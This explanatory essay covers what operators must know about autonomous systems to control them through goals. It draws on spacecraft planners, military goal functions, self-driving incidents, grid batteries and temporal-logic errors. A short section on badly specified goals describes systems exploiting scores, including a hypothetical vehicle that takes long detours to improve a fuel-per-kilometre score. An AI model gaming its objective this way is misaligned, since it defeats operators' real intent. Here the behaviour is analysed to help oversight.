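# What operators must understand about an AI system to control it by goals

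## What is goal-based control, and what does it ask the operator to know?

In goal-based control, a person states the outcomes they want, the limits the machine must respect and the priorities among them, and the machine chooses the actions. That person is called the operator, and can also watch, correct or stop the machine. Space engineers and military researchers worked on the idea well before the present wave of AI. It now also describes how people use AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a large language model, that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. For example, a traveller might tell an agent to find the cheapest flight that lands before noon. Finding the cheapest flight is the goal, landing before noon is the limit, and the agent decides which websites to search and in what order.

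Most operators of such systems are not technical experts, and goal-based control is appealing partly because it seems to spare them from becoming experts. How much it spares them depends on what they need to know about the system to stay in charge of it.

### Commands, tasks and goals

An operator can direct a spacecraft to turn towards something it is about to photograph in several ways. Traditionally, controllers send a timed sequence of commands. In an example from *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, one command turns on thruster A at a stated day, hour, minute and second, and another turns it off 2.3 seconds later. An operator can also assign a task by naming a job, such as "turn to target T", and the craft runs a routine that programmers wrote for that job. An operator who sets a goal states only a condition the craft should meet, without naming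 a job. In the paper's example, the condition is that while camera 1 is photographing target T, the craft's attitude (its orientation in space) should be f(T), the orientation that T calls for.

The difference matters when conditions depart from the forecast. If the craft has drifted so that the planned burn would point it in the wrong direction, a craft under traditional control abandons the sequence and stays nearly inactive until Earth sends a new one. A goal-based controller works out a different burn, or skips the burn if the craft already points the right way. Timed sequences work well enough for a deep-space probe in its cruise phase, when the equations of celestial mechanics predict most changes, but they work badly around people and complex equipment.

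The operator gives up predictability. Freed and colleagues describe small steps from commands to full autonomy. Mission managers might first let the software adjust the timing of actions, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and eventually let it choose which goals to pursue and which to drop. Each step makes the machine more adaptive and its behaviour harder to foresee. In the mid-2000s, managers mostly refused to fly such software because people could not easily inspect its decisions and so could not evaluate them. The designers of one early system, the Remote Agent on the Deep Space One probe, meant it to run the spacecraft for the whole mission, but it was given only partial control for two non-critical weeks.

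Operators have since moved partway toward goal-based control. An onboard planner has managed the schedule of NASA's Perseverance rover since October 2023, and by late September 2025 it had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, according to Chien (2025) in *Trusted AI on Mars*. People still list the activities, but the planner schedules when the rover wakes, sleeps and preheats its instruments. It also shifts activities when others end early or late, and runs optional ones if the rover has energy to spare. In December 2025, an AI model also planned the rover's route on two demonstration drives, a job human drivers had done for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

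### The goal function

Engineers could in principle stay with commands and tasks by writing a procedure for everything that might happen to a machine. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, call this infeasible because the state-action space, the set of all pairings of a situation with an action, would grow too large. For example, twenty true-or-false conditions make 1,048,576 situations, and thirty make more than a billion.

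Werkhoven and colleagues conclude that machines must learn to assess and manage themselves when something unexpected happens, and that people must take on a new role, supplying objectives or goal functions instead of procedures. These include rules, constraints and moral values, and they specify the utility of every possible outcome of the machine's actions. Nobody can assign a value to each outcome individually, just as nobody can write a procedure for every situation, so a formula has to calculate the values.

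A goal function is such a formula. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

U = w1·g1 + w2·g2 + ... + wn·gn

Each g is the score of an outcome on one goal, each w is the weight of that goal, and U is the total value, or utility. The system predicts what each available action would lead to, computes U for the result and takes the action with the highest total. (Outcomes are usually uncertain, so a real system also needs a rule for combining the possible ones.)

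Elands, Huizing and colleagues illustrate the idea with an autonomous vehicle that has to balance travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety while carrying a passenger. Suppose it scores two possible routes from 0 to 1 on each goal, where higher is better. The numbers here are invented.

| Goal | Motorway | Country road | Weights, speed first | Weights, environment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
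| Travel time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Comfort | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Environment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With speed first, the motorway scores 0.79 and the country road 0.61, so the vehicle takes the motorway. With the environment first, the motorway scores 0.58 and the country road 0.75, so it takes the country road. Outside conditions can also change the choice, even if the passenger changes nothing. If a traffic jam cuts the motorway's travel-time score to 0.3, its total under the speed-first weights falls to 0.49, and the vehicle switches to the country road.

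The weights determine how much of one goal can be traded for another. Under the speed-first weights, a gain of 0.1 in travel time makes up for a loss of 0.25 in safety. A passenger who set the safety weight at 0.2 has agreed to that trade, perhaps without noticing, and cannot judge whether it is sensible without knowing how the vehicle measures safety.

A constraint works differently, because no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking it. If the operator forbids any route with a safety score under 0.75, the system rejects the motorway, whatever its total. Elands and colleagues suggest hard-coding some rules as a "red line". They accept that the system may then choose a solution of lower utility, as here, where the hurried passenger gets 0.61 instead of 0.79, but they expect people to trust the system more and understand its behaviour faster. Spacecraft software has combined the two methods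 for some time. *Providing Goal-Based Autonomy for Commanding a Spacecraft* (2008) describes an onboard program for when scientists request more observations than the craft can carry out. The program selects the set that scores highest on a quality metric without exceeding the craft's resources.

### Separating the "what" from the "how"

Elands and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, centred a framework for controlling military systems on the goal function. Several parties contribute to this function. The legislature supplies ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, which should preferably hold for any operation. For each mission, the government and military authorities add strategic goals and constraints, namely the rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function that complies with all of these. Engineers build a system that follows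 the function and must never be able to change it.

The framework separates the goal function, which specifies what the system should achieve, from the problem-solving, which determines how. Elands and colleagues point out that programmers of task-oriented systems often embed the objective in the problem-solving code, so it is hard to update after deployment and, in practice, the manufacturer has chosen it. When the goal function is separate, legislators can write it and outsiders can inspect it without either having to read the planning software.

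Commanders keep some control over how the system pursues its goals. Before a mission, they can ask the system what their goal function would lead to in hypothetical scenarios. The system estimates the present state of the world, predicts the effects of possible actions, and explains the best course of action to the commander, who can approve or veto it. During the mission, the system reports how well it is meeting the goals. The commander or an operator can abort if it performs well below expectations or acts against its goal function. But anyone who overrides the system's plan may have to justify that decision to the judicial authorities.

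Elands and colleagues wrote that these claims "remain to be validated", and TNO's later publications are more cautious. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes a wider process for settling goals and values with all the parties involved, and calls it promising but still heavily under research. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) lists goal functions as one method among several, alongside fixed rules, predefined behaviour and learning from data that people have selected, and says no single method suits every system. The original framework is therefore a proposal for dividing the work, and whether commanders can do their share still needs to be tested.

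### May the operator ignore the "how"?

Operators can sometimes choose a goal sensibly without knowing how the machine will achieve it. For example, a passenger can choose between a fast route and a clean one without knowing how a route-finding algorithm works. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control without mentioning such knowledge: someone with a plausible goal g is in control if they have a system s that is sufficient to realise it reliably, written f(g, s) = yes. But the operator still has to find out whether the system is sufficient for a given goal. Under this definition, a person can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other, so a system's good record on one goal is limited evidence about how reliably it will achieve a different one.

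The commander's powers in the TNO framework also require knowledge. A veto is only useful to a commander who can tell a bad plan from a good one, and noticing performance "well below expectations" requires having some expectations. The 2023 paper adds a harder requirement. The system's models of the world and of moral harm are approximations, and the human operator must take over in situations they do not cover. To do that in time, the operator needs some idea of what the models contain, because the system has no obvious way to warn about something they leave out.

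Freed and colleagues describe an example from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where an autonomous control system with some 200 sensors and actuators ran a water recovery plant during a year-long test. Partway through, the engineers had to purge some tubes by hand. Purging often lowered the pressure, which triggered an automatic shutdown because the controller could not distinguish a purge from a fault. The software team fixed this by adding a flag that staff could set before purging to suspend the shutdown for twenty minutes. Everyone agreed on the goal throughout, but staff had to know what the controller could and could not distinguish before they could work alongside it.

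Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expect the same need to grow as spacecraft move from timed sequences to goals. In *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) warn that people may be unable to state formally what they want or to see the trade-offs. They want tools that help operators express their intent and build a shared understanding of how the planning algorithm behaves. One of their tools simulates many missions under varying conditions so that, before sending goals, the team can see which ones the spacecraft would probably meet.

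### What there is to understand, and how deeply

Researchers do not agree on what it means to understand a system. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) draws on 222 papers and finds many terms, such as transparency, explainability and scrutability, which people often use interchangeably while assuming different things about users. Understanding might mean knowing about a single output, the process behind it, how to interact with the system, or its wider background, such as who developed it and how. The paper also points out that a rigorous understanding is not necessarily useful, which matters for operators with limited time.

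In goal-based control, system understanding is an operator's knowledge of the system's decision mechanism, internal representation, and limits, so far as control depends on them. The decision mechanism is the procedure by which the system uses a goal and its information to choose an action. The internal representation is the set of data structures that store the information the system treats as true; anything they leave out cannot affect its choices. The limits are the conditions under which the system's estimates or actions become unreliable.

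Perseverance's operators sometimes need to know how its planner makes decisions. To save computing time, the planner does not backtrack. Once it has scheduled an activity, it does not move it to make room for another, so an activity placed early can crowd out a later one that would have fitted under a different arrangement. Chien notes that on some Martian days the ground team has to be aware of the order in which the planner searches. Someone who knew only the rover's goals would have no reason to think about that order.

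Operators can hold such knowledge at different depths. A mental model is what a person believes about how a system behaves or works, whether or not it is right. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who has learned that a computer keeps typed text only after someone presses "save", and can therefore predict that switching it off too soon will lose the work. This model is functional because the novice doesn't need to know what memory or a disk is. It doesn't help when the computer won't power on. A person who knows that current runs from the socket through a power supply to the circuit board has a structural model and can check each part in turn.

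The same fact about a machine can belong to either kind of model. The owner of an autonomous car may know that it drives badly in snow, which is functional knowledge of a limit. If she also knows that the car finds its lane by the painted markings, she can foresee trouble on a newly resurfaced road that has no markings yet.

Structural models are the harder kind to acquire. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a set of teaching notes, recommends them for dealing with breakdowns but warns that people rarely learn them from use alone. The staff of the water recovery plant learned slowly even with the software's developers at hand. As sensors and pumps wore out, neither the water engineers nor the control engineers could at first tell whether a fault was in the hardware or the software, and they took about six months to get good at it. The Perseverance team instead trained its staff in advance, and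 more than 150 of them had completed a seven-session course with over ten hours of material before the planner took over.

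## Why can the same goal produce different behaviour in different systems?

A machine's behaviour depends on the machine as well as its goal. Two vehicles with the same goal function and weights can take different roads because they handle uncertainty differently, hold different information or rely on estimates that no longer fit the conditions. An operator who has checked only the goal cannot predict which road either vehicle will take.

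### One goal and two roads

Suppose a vehicle scores each route from 0 to 100 on speed and on safety, and combines the scores like this (the numbers are invented):

U = (1 − w) · Speed + w · Safety

The passenger sets w, the weight on safety, at 0.6. Route A is a mountain road with a Speed of 100. Its Safety is 100 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the surface is slippery and Safety is 0. Route B is a valley road with a Speed of 60 and a Safety of 100 for certain.

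Route A is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 100 if the surface is good and 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 if it is slippery. Route B is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84. The goal function only gives a value to each of these three outcomes. It does not determine whether Route A, with a 0.9 chance of 100 and a 0.1 chance of 40, is better than Route B, with a certain 84.

Which route a system takes depends on its decision mechanism. A system that averages the outcomes, weighted by their probability, scores A at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 and takes it. A system that judges each route by its worst outcome scores A at 40 and takes B. Elands and colleagues list both rules as ways for a military system to compare courses of action (they call the average "expected utility"), but they don't say who should choose between them.

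The passenger could try to correct the vehicle by changing w, but the effect of w also depends on the rule. Under averaging, A scores 100 − 10w and B scores 60 + 40w, so the vehicle switches to B when w rises above 0.8. Under the worst-case rule, A scores 100 − 100w, and the vehicle switches when w rises above 2/7, or about 0.29. A passenger who picks a weight between 0.29 and 0.8 gets the mountain road from one vehicle and the valley road from the other.

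Either rule can be reasonable. Averaging suits someone who makes many trips and can tolerate an occasional bad one. The worst-case rule suits someone who cannot tolerate a single bad outcome, but it ignores probability, so A would still score 40 if the chance of a slippery surface were one in a million. It also depends heavily on which outcomes the designer has listed. If the designer adds a tiny chance of a Safety of 0 on the valley road, B's worst case becomes 0.4 × 60 = 24. That is below A's 40, so a vehicle using the worst-case rule takes the mountain road.

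At w = 0.6, the averaging vehicle chooses A until its estimate of the danger passes 16/60, or about 27 per cent. Passengers can understand this without the algebra if they are told that the car takes the faster road unless it estimates the chance of danger to be above roughly one in four, and they can object to that rule if they wish.

A system's internal representation can make the passenger's choice of weight irrelevant. If the system has no data on slippery surfaces, it scores A, the mountain road, at 100 whatever weight w the passenger gives to safety. B scores 60 + 40w, which is below 100 for every weight below 1. Even a passenger who sets w at 0.99, and so cares about almost nothing except safety, gets the mountain road, because A scores 100 and B scores 99.6.

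Limits cause a different failure. Suppose that in snow the true chance of a slippery surface is 0.4, but the system keeps using 0.1. It still scores A at 94 and takes it. The correct score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, which is lower than B's 84. The vehicle may have chosen well all summer, so the passenger could not foresee this error from its record. The passenger could force it onto the valley road by raising w above 0.8, but then it would take that slow road on dry days too.

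| System, with w = 0.6 | Its score for A | Its score for B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages outcomes | 94 | 84 | A |
| Judges by the worst outcome | 40 | 84 | B |
| Averages, with no data on the hazard | 100 | 84 | A |
| Averages, with an outdated risk in snow | 94 (correctly 76) | 84 | A, though B is better |

Spacecraft engineers have long separated reasoning from information in their software. Freed and colleagues describe a general reasoning "engine", which engineers can reuse from mission to mission, and a separate body of "domain knowledge" about the particular craft. Trust in the whole system depends on that knowledge being correct. For the Remote Agent on Deep Space One, software researchers and spacecraft engineers wrote the models of the craft together and revised them many times. The project's final report recommended tools that would let spacecraft experts write the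 models themselves. People who know the craft can check such models more easily than they can check code, so operators who can't program can inspect part of the system.

### A hazard the software could not represent properly

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how the software represented her. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software tracked her until the crash, but it did not correctly predict her path.

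The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In Tempe, it switched several times between classifying the woman as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement at each switch. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle and treated her as stationary. A tenth of a second later, it still classified her as a bicycle but predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path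 until 1.2 seconds before impact.

A heavier weight on pedestrian safety would have made no difference in the earlier seconds, because the software's model of the road included no pedestrian about to cross. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' summary that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The summary simplifies the mechanism, but a test driver could have acted on it.

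The driver also needed to know what the vehicle would do in an emergency. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave no alert during that second. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the vehicle sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe, this happened 0.2 seconds before impact. A plain sentence could also have conveyed that the car might not brake hard in an emergency, so the driver would have to. Knowing this would have helped only a driver who was watching the road. According to the NTSB, this driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before impact.

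### A hazard the software detected and drove into

A case similar to the mountain road in snow occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that floodwater in San Antonio swept the car away and that no one was hurt.

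Here the software did represent the hazard, but the car kept driving. The software may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated it correctly but given it too little weight. We can't tell which from the filing, because its field for the cause is blank. The two faults need different repairs but look the same from outside the car.

According to Waymo's filing, which does not give the cause, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane on a faster road. That description of the limit was enough to act on. On the day of the incident, the company began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with driving systems produced from March 2022 onwards, while it worked on a permanent fix.

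A system's limits are much easier to describe after an incident than before one. In November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both limits are simple to explain, but a list of known limits leaves out any that experience has not yet revealed.

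### How far ahead the system plans

Systems with the same goal can behave differently because they have different planning horizons. A system's planning horizon is how much of the future it takes into account when it chooses an action. Suppose two programs each aim to get the most value from a battery with one hour of charge left. It is two in the afternoon, electricity sells for $900 per megawatt-hour, and the price will reach $1,500 at seven. A program that plans 50 minutes ahead sells the charge now, while one that plans a full day ahead waits.

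The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's electricity grid, uses software with both kinds of horizon. Its day-ahead market plans over 24 hours, while its real-time market, which adjusts supply during the day, could plan only 50 minutes ahead in September 2022, according to *Performance of Batteries in CAISO During the 2022 Heat Wave* (Bautista Alderete, 2023).

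On 6 September 2022, during a ten-day heatwave, demand on the grid reached a record 52,061 megawatts. The batteries began discharging heavily at about half past one. Between three and four they were supplying 1,500 megawatts or more, well before the evening hours when solar power fades and batteries are most useful. By evening they had too little charge to run at full capacity for four hours. The grid's managers could not cover their required reserves and prepared to cut off up to 800 megawatts of demand, the last step before rolling blackouts. They avoided the blackouts, partly because the batteries still had some charge.

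Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024), in *Opinion on Order 831 Rules for Bidding above the Soft Offer Cap*, agree that the real-time software cannot look far enough ahead to work out what stored energy will be worth later, but they put most of the blame for that afternoon on slow bidding. Battery owners who wanted to save their charge had to raise their asking price, and a new price took at least 75 minutes to take effect, so they could not make the software save the energy in time. A price cap of $1,000 also stopped owners from asking for more, though by the paper's estimate this affected perhaps a few hundred megawatts.

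The software plans less than an hour ahead, so it will not save energy for the evening unless someone makes it. To correct for this, grid staff also need to know how much charge to hold back and when to release it. They can require batteries to keep a minimum charge. On 16 August 2023, such limits held back about 20 batteries during a sudden rise in prices, and Bushnell and colleagues think the limits may have caused the rise. Mistakes in setting these limits can now have larger effects, because battery capacity in CAISO's area grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 13,000 in December 2024 (CAISO, 2025).

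### Searching for a plan without checking every plan

A system can have a sound goal, accurate information and a long horizon and still miss the best plan, because checking every possible plan would take too long. Designers then use approximate search, which examines only some of them. The scheduler on the Perseverance rover, for example, never moves an activity once it has placed it.

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains why the rover's scheduler does not backtrack. The rover's processor is more than a thousand times slower than a desktop chip from 2016, and the scheduler gets only part of its time. Even without backtracking, the designers allowed 60 seconds for a run.

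Suppose a survey needs the rover's arm for two hours and can start at any time from ten until two, while a drilling job needs the arm from ten until noon. If the scheduler places the survey first, it starts the survey at ten and the drilling no longer fits. If it places the drilling first, both fit. The goals and facts are the same in both cases, and only the order of placement differs. The software sets that order by rules of thumb and then adjusts it, so it is not simply the scientists' own ranking.

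The scientists cannot tell from the goal why an activity is missing, because they regard every activity they submit as mandatory. Loosening the requirements of other activities may not help either, because changing an activity that comes after the point of failure in the scheduler's order has no effect. So the engineers built a tool called Crosscheck. It reruns the scheduler with only the first half of the list leading up to the missing activity, checks whether the missing activity now fits, and keeps halving the range until it finds the earliest point of failure. With 64 activities, this takes about six runs. Crosscheck then tests the activity's requirements singly, in pairs, in threes and so on, until it finds the smallest group that cannot all be met at once.

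A scientist who knew that the scheduler doesn't move activities it has already placed would understand why a feasible activity can be missing from the schedule. But the team needed Crosscheck to identify which requirement had blocked a particular activity on a particular day.

### Estimates outside the training data

In the two-route example, someone could have entered the 0.1 risk by hand. Many systems instead learn their estimates from data, and those estimates may be unreliable in conditions the data do not cover. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in AI models that had learned from past weather. It used cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the location's 1979 to 2017 record for that month, including 162,751 cases of heat.

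Across all weather, most of the AI models beat the leading physics-based model, which calculates forecasts from equations for the atmosphere. But in record-breaking weather, the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, as if softly capped near the old extremes, and the errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. An official who chose a model for heat warnings by its average accuracy would have chosen one that was weak on record-hot days, when warnings matter most.

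The finding does not apply to every AI weather model. The tested models produce a single forecast, whereas newer ones produce a range of possible outcomes, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*. They used records set in 2022 to compare four of the newer models with a physics-based system that also forecasts a range. The AI models did better on heat and cold at almost every forecast length, including when the weather broke the old record by a wide margin. On wind, the AI models' advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds that such models miss far fewer heat records than physics-based ones, though it does not rule out that they have limits beyond their training data.

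An official could have used the sentence "this model's forecasts are too mild when records fall" if it had named the model. The broader claim "AI underestimates record heat" would have led someone with one of the newer models to distrust the better forecast.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Van Velthoven and colleagues attribute part of the underestimation to the goal that developers give such models in training. A goal function is badly specified when it leaves out or mismeasures something the developers care about. A system exploits such a function when it scores highly in a way they did not want.

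Developers often train forecasting models to minimise squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happens. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees. A forecast of 35 is off by 5 either way, for a squared error of 25. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 0 or 100, for an average of 50. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 35, a temperature that will not occur, and it doesn't show the even chance of dangerous heat. The model is doing what it was trained to do. Officials who use the forecast need to be told that it is an average of plausible futures, so the real peak may be higher.

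Researchers can make a similar error when they test forecasts. If they score models only on days when the weather broke a record, they favour models that predict too many records, and a model that predicted one every day might do well. Zhang and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They checked for it by repeating their test on cases selected by whether the forecast, rather than the weather, broke a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every case, so false alarms counted against a model.

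A smoothed forecast is a mild form of exploitation, because the model only outputs a number. A system that acts can change what happens in order to raise its score. Suppose a vehicle measures environmental impact as fuel per kilometre. A 10-kilometre trip through town at 8 litres per 100 kilometres burns 0.8 litres. A 20-kilometre detour on open roads at 5 litres per 100 kilometres burns 1 litre but scores better. A passenger who is told that the car counts fuel per kilometre knows exactly how the score works, but still has to work out that it favours long detours.

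### Would a complete goal function make this knowledge unnecessary?

One could argue that the goal function is incomplete in all these cases. If passengers dislike risk, the function should include that dislike, and if energy is worth more in the evening, it should include that too. On this view, an operator with a complete enough goal function would not need to learn anything about the machine. The TNO framework's separation of "what" from "how" gives this view some support.

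The argument works for part of the decision mechanism. Suppose the passenger adds a constraint that rules out any route with more than a 5 per cent chance of scoring 0 for Safety. This excludes Route A, so the vehicle that averages outcomes and the vehicle that considers only the worst case both take Route B. For this trip, the passenger no longer needs to know which rule the vehicle uses.

A better goal can also make up for a short horizon. If the battery software valued each megawatt-hour left at the end of its 50 minutes at $1,500, it would not sell for $900. The operator would not need to know that the software doesn't consider the evening, but the goal's author would, and would have to consider the evening when setting the $1,500 figure. California's battery owners were supposed to supply such a figure through their asking prices, but the delay and the cap hindered them.

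A goal function gives values to outcomes, but it does not make the system's estimates of their likelihood correct. A vehicle with no data on slippery surfaces calculates a risk of zero for a slippery mountain road, so the road passes a 5 per cent risk limit and any stricter one. Outdated estimates can cause the same error. If a road has a risk of 2 per cent on dry days and 30 per cent in snow, a system that kept using the dry figure would accept it all winter. The author of the goal could add a rule that treats a road as dangerous when data about its surface are missing. But the author has to know enough about the system to think of this rule, and it works only if the system records which data are missing.

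A more complete goal also does not improve the search. Perseverance's scientists already treat every activity as mandatory, and the scheduler can still miss an arrangement that would fit them all. Adding terms to the goal would usually give the scheduler more to calculate in the same 60 seconds.

Elands and colleagues expect manufacturers to test a system with a variety of goals and scenarios before use. Where the tests match the real conditions, an operator can rely on the results without knowing how the system produced them. But the operator still has to know which conditions the tests covered and recognise when the system has left them. For example, a passenger in a vehicle that passed every test on dry roads needs to know that it wasn't tested in snow.

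## How do people go wrong when they write goals for a machine?

Suppose a hospital manager sets goals for a delivery robot, and the robot wakes patients at night. She may have wanted the wrong thing, the fastest possible deliveries, because she never considered noise. She may have wanted the right thing but written it wrongly, with a rule that requires quiet only at the start of the night. Or she may have written a correct rule, "be quiet near sleeping patients", but misjudged how the robot would apply it, because the robot treats patients as asleep only if their room light is off.

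Only the misjudgement about the lights is a failure to understand the system. Knowing more about the robot would not have helped the manager decide what to want or how to word it. Trainers therefore need to find out which of these errors operators make. Most experiments on goal-writing have measured errors of wording.

### Goals in temporal logic

Engineers who want to state a goal without ambiguity often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. In a widely used version, linear temporal logic (LTL), a run of the system is a sequence of states, and a formula is true or false of the whole sequence. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if", LTL has four main operators.

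| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always x | G | x holds now and in every later state |
| eventually x | F | x holds now or in some later state |
| next x | X | x holds in the next state |
| x until y | U | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

Readers often misread "until" in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of the word in English. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't suggest that the robot must leave as soon as the battery is full. The LTL operator has only the looser meaning, so a robot satisfies "motor on until at destination" even if its motor keeps running after it arrives. But LTL is stricter than many readers expect in requiring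 that the condition after "until" eventually be met, so a robot that keeps its motor on and never arrives breaks the rule.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic (LTL) in a talk and the audience, some of whom knew LTL, missed it. They asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before to translate between formulas and English. About half of the students in one survey, and nine of the eleven in another, thought "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added novices and specialists, and also covered a version of LTL for sequences that end.

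| Group | Respondents | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on an AI course that taught LTL, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly from a temporal-logic symposium | 24 | 20% | 34% |
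| Engineering students, after reading a textbook | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| The same class, after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more errors writing formulas than reading them, and even specialists got about a third of the formulas they wrote wrong.

One question asked for a formula that is true if a red light is on exactly once. A common wrong answer was:

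eventually (red and next always not red)

This requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off, but it puts no condition on what came before. If the light goes on, off, on again and then off for good, the formula is true, because the second flash meets the condition. A correct formula also keeps the light off before its only flash:

(not red) until (red and next always not red)

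Fourteen people in the later study made this mistake, researchers among them.

These are errors in writing the formulas, and knowing a particular machine could not have prevented them, because the questions were about simple things such as a panel of lights and involved no planning software. Respondents also had no tools for testing their formulas. In practice, such tools might have caught some of the mistakes.

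### Checking a goal that someone else wrote

An operator might let an engineer write the goal and only check the result. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check goals written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds quantities and time limits to the logical operators above. An STL formula can require, for example, that a robot's speed fall below 2 at some point between 5 and 10 steps from now.

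The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups, who specialise in such notations. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win for blue, some would lose, or no plan could meet them.

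On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards "valid", and they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the constraints allowed.

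Some participants saw constraints as indented English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula. They tended to prefer the text, but neither format significantly improved their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The task was new to everyone and mistakes had no serious consequences, so the 45 per cent does not estimate how professionals would perform at work. It does count against the common claim that people can easily interpret such specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone except its own authors.

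Participants did not need to know how the blue team would choose among the permitted plans, because the question was about all of them. An operator of a real robot might know that its planner always takes the shortest permitted route, and could then ignore a losing plan that takes a longer one. This knowledge can make up for a loose specification, but only until someone replaces the planner.

### Help with the notation

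Operators could avoid writing formulas by stating goals in English and having a language model translate them, but early results were poor. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The specialised translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7 per cent of the time, but only 27.8 per cent of its formulas had the right meaning.

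Newer general-purpose models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found them accurate enough to be useful in practice without special training, though some of their formulas looked right but meant something else. An operator who can't read LTL would not notice such an error, and automatic checking might not catch it either. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that software that checks a plan against a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan. Short requests can also be mistranslated. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), the complexity of the correct formula predicted failure more consistently than the length of the English text.

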